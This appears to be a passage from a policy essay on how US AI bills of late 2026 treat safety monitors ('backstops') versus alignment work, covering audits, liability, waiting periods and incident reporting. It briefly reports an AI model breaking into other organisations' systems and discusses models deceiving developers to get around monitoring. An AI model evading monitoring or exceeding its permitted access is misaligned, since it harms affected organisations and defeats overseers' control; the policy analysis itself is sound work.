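Charging a company for the failures its monitor catches gives it a reason to hide them or to buy a monitor that detects fewer. Any such charge should therefore come with auditors who can read the monitor's records directly and a much larger penalty for concealment. Where that is impossible, publishing the failures is probably more useful than charging for them, so a regulator should drop the charge.

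### What the proposals of late 2026 would do

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that US law should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. By early December, Congress was discussing three bills. The SAFE AI Act is a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, the MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, and the FRONTIER Act is a revised version of a bill from July. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced AI tested, and let the government block dangerous models.

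None is law, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The White House could still resist a bill.

| Condition | Proposals that would help | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum alignment standard | SAFE and MONITOR, if the government makes one a condition of release | An explicit minimum, measured with the backstop off |
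| Outside measurement | All four | Agreed methods and enough qualified testers |
| Caught failures | SAFE and FRONTIER, for serious incidents | Regular publication of blocked attempts |
| Wider use | All four, in different ways | A link between each new use and alignment results |
| Separate layers and rehearsal | SAFE provides emergency orders to halt a model | Rehearsals and plans for losing a backstop |
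| Accurate description | None | A rule on how companies describe backstops |
| Charge for relying on the backstop | SAFE, partly, through liability | A cost for failures that the backstop catches |

The gap in the first row matters most. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves it open. The bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after safety measures. A good monitor lowers that risk and, by allowing wider use, raises the benefits, so a developer could pass with a poorly aligned model and an excellent monitor. The bill would also require a yearly outside audit, but the audit would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company whose framework let monitoring replace alignment could pass that too. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill sets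 no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE draft leaves more room for a minimum for alignment, since models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which would give a regulator the power that Guest and colleagues recommend. Either regulator could still approve a model based on its backstop, and groups that want stronger rules may overlook this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. A standard for total risk would satisfy that request without protecting alignment work.

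The proposals do better on outside measurement. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. In the July version of FRONTIER, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to document weaknesses, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable fault, which would make the important ones harder to find. These assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

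The July text also comes close to covering one kind of caught failure. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most attempts that a company's monitor blocks would fall outside this definition. The sponsors of the SAFE draft promise incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). How much this helps will depend on whether the final text counts near misses.

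On wider use, Amodei and the SAFE draft focus on one especially risky job, building the next AI system. Amodei's proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for this. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight.

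A wait helps alignment only if someone uses it to look for problems and can extend it when they find one. It may also be too short. In January, one of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and the company took about seven months to discover it. Even a 90-day wait would have ended about four months before the discovery. Limits on AI research also don't restrict an agent that makes bank transfers. The July version of FRONTIER is broader in this respect, because adding a significant new feature to a model could require a new risk assessment.

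Of the three bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE draft as holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. In the alignment-effort model, this liability raises L, the developer's own loss from a failure. If other people previously bore nine tenths of the loss, full liability would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. But liability applies only to harm the backstop misses, so a developer could still respond to a better backstop by doing less alignment work. Making the developer liable instead of its business customers may also have little effect. When Tsoy added this change to the model, the results were similar, perhaps because the two sides can adjust the fees between them.

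A regulator should also check which companies the law covers. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models above a certain size and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Rules like these leave out a medical software company that adds a monitor to another developer's model, even though the monitor could lead that developer to do less alignment work.

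Support for a principle doesn't guarantee support for a strong bill. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Amodei asked for more in his essay six weeks later, so the useful comparison will be between that essay and whatever text the company supports next.

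### When a backstop shouldn't wait

The main objection to all these conditions is that they could delay a backstop that people need now. Suppose the company's agent is in use without a monitor and causes ten serious incidents a year. A monitor that catches nine in ten attempts is ready, but the regulator won't approve it until an audit finishes in six months. Customers suffer five incidents during the wait, compared with an average of half an incident with the monitor.

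If the audit's only effect is to stop the company from halving its alignment team, it prevents one incident a year from then on. Customers would be worse off overall for the first four and a half years. By then the company would probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor, so the regulator should have approved the monitor at once.

Waiting looks better if the company would respond to the monitor by letting the agent make bank transfers, because customers would suffer 12 incidents a year with the monitor and ten without it. But the regulator could instead cut incidents to one a year straight away by approving the monitor now, on condition that the company adds no new uses and keeps its alignment team while the audit runs.

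The objection therefore holds when a dangerous system is already in use, nobody can or will withdraw it, and meeting the condition takes time. It applies most clearly to emergency responders, who shouldn't have to wait for an alignment audit before disconnecting an agent that is attacking a hospital. It is much weaker before release, because the company can protect customers by not releasing the agent until it meets the conditions.

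Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right that a pause isn't feasible, companies will keep releasing stronger systems before alignment research is finished, and more backstops will have to be added before all the conditions are in place. The conditions will then need a deadline, because without one they may never be put in place.

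The SAFE draft has this problem because its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". The order is sensible, since the power to stop a dangerous model is urgent. But in the meantime, a company could point to the government's power to step in while no federal standard required it to improve its models' alignment. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was somewhat quicker, with regulations due within 180 days and company safety frameworks within a year.

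From the first day, the regulator could require each company's new models to attempt serious harm no more often than its current ones, as measured by the company on a fixed set of tasks with the backstop off. This condition needs no agreed national standard. It would let a company with badly aligned models leave them that way for a while, and the company could choose easy tasks if nobody checked them. But cutting alignment work would be risky for the company from the start, and the regulator could later replace the condition with a proper minimum standard. Permission to rely on the backstop would expire on a fixed date unless the company had met that standard.
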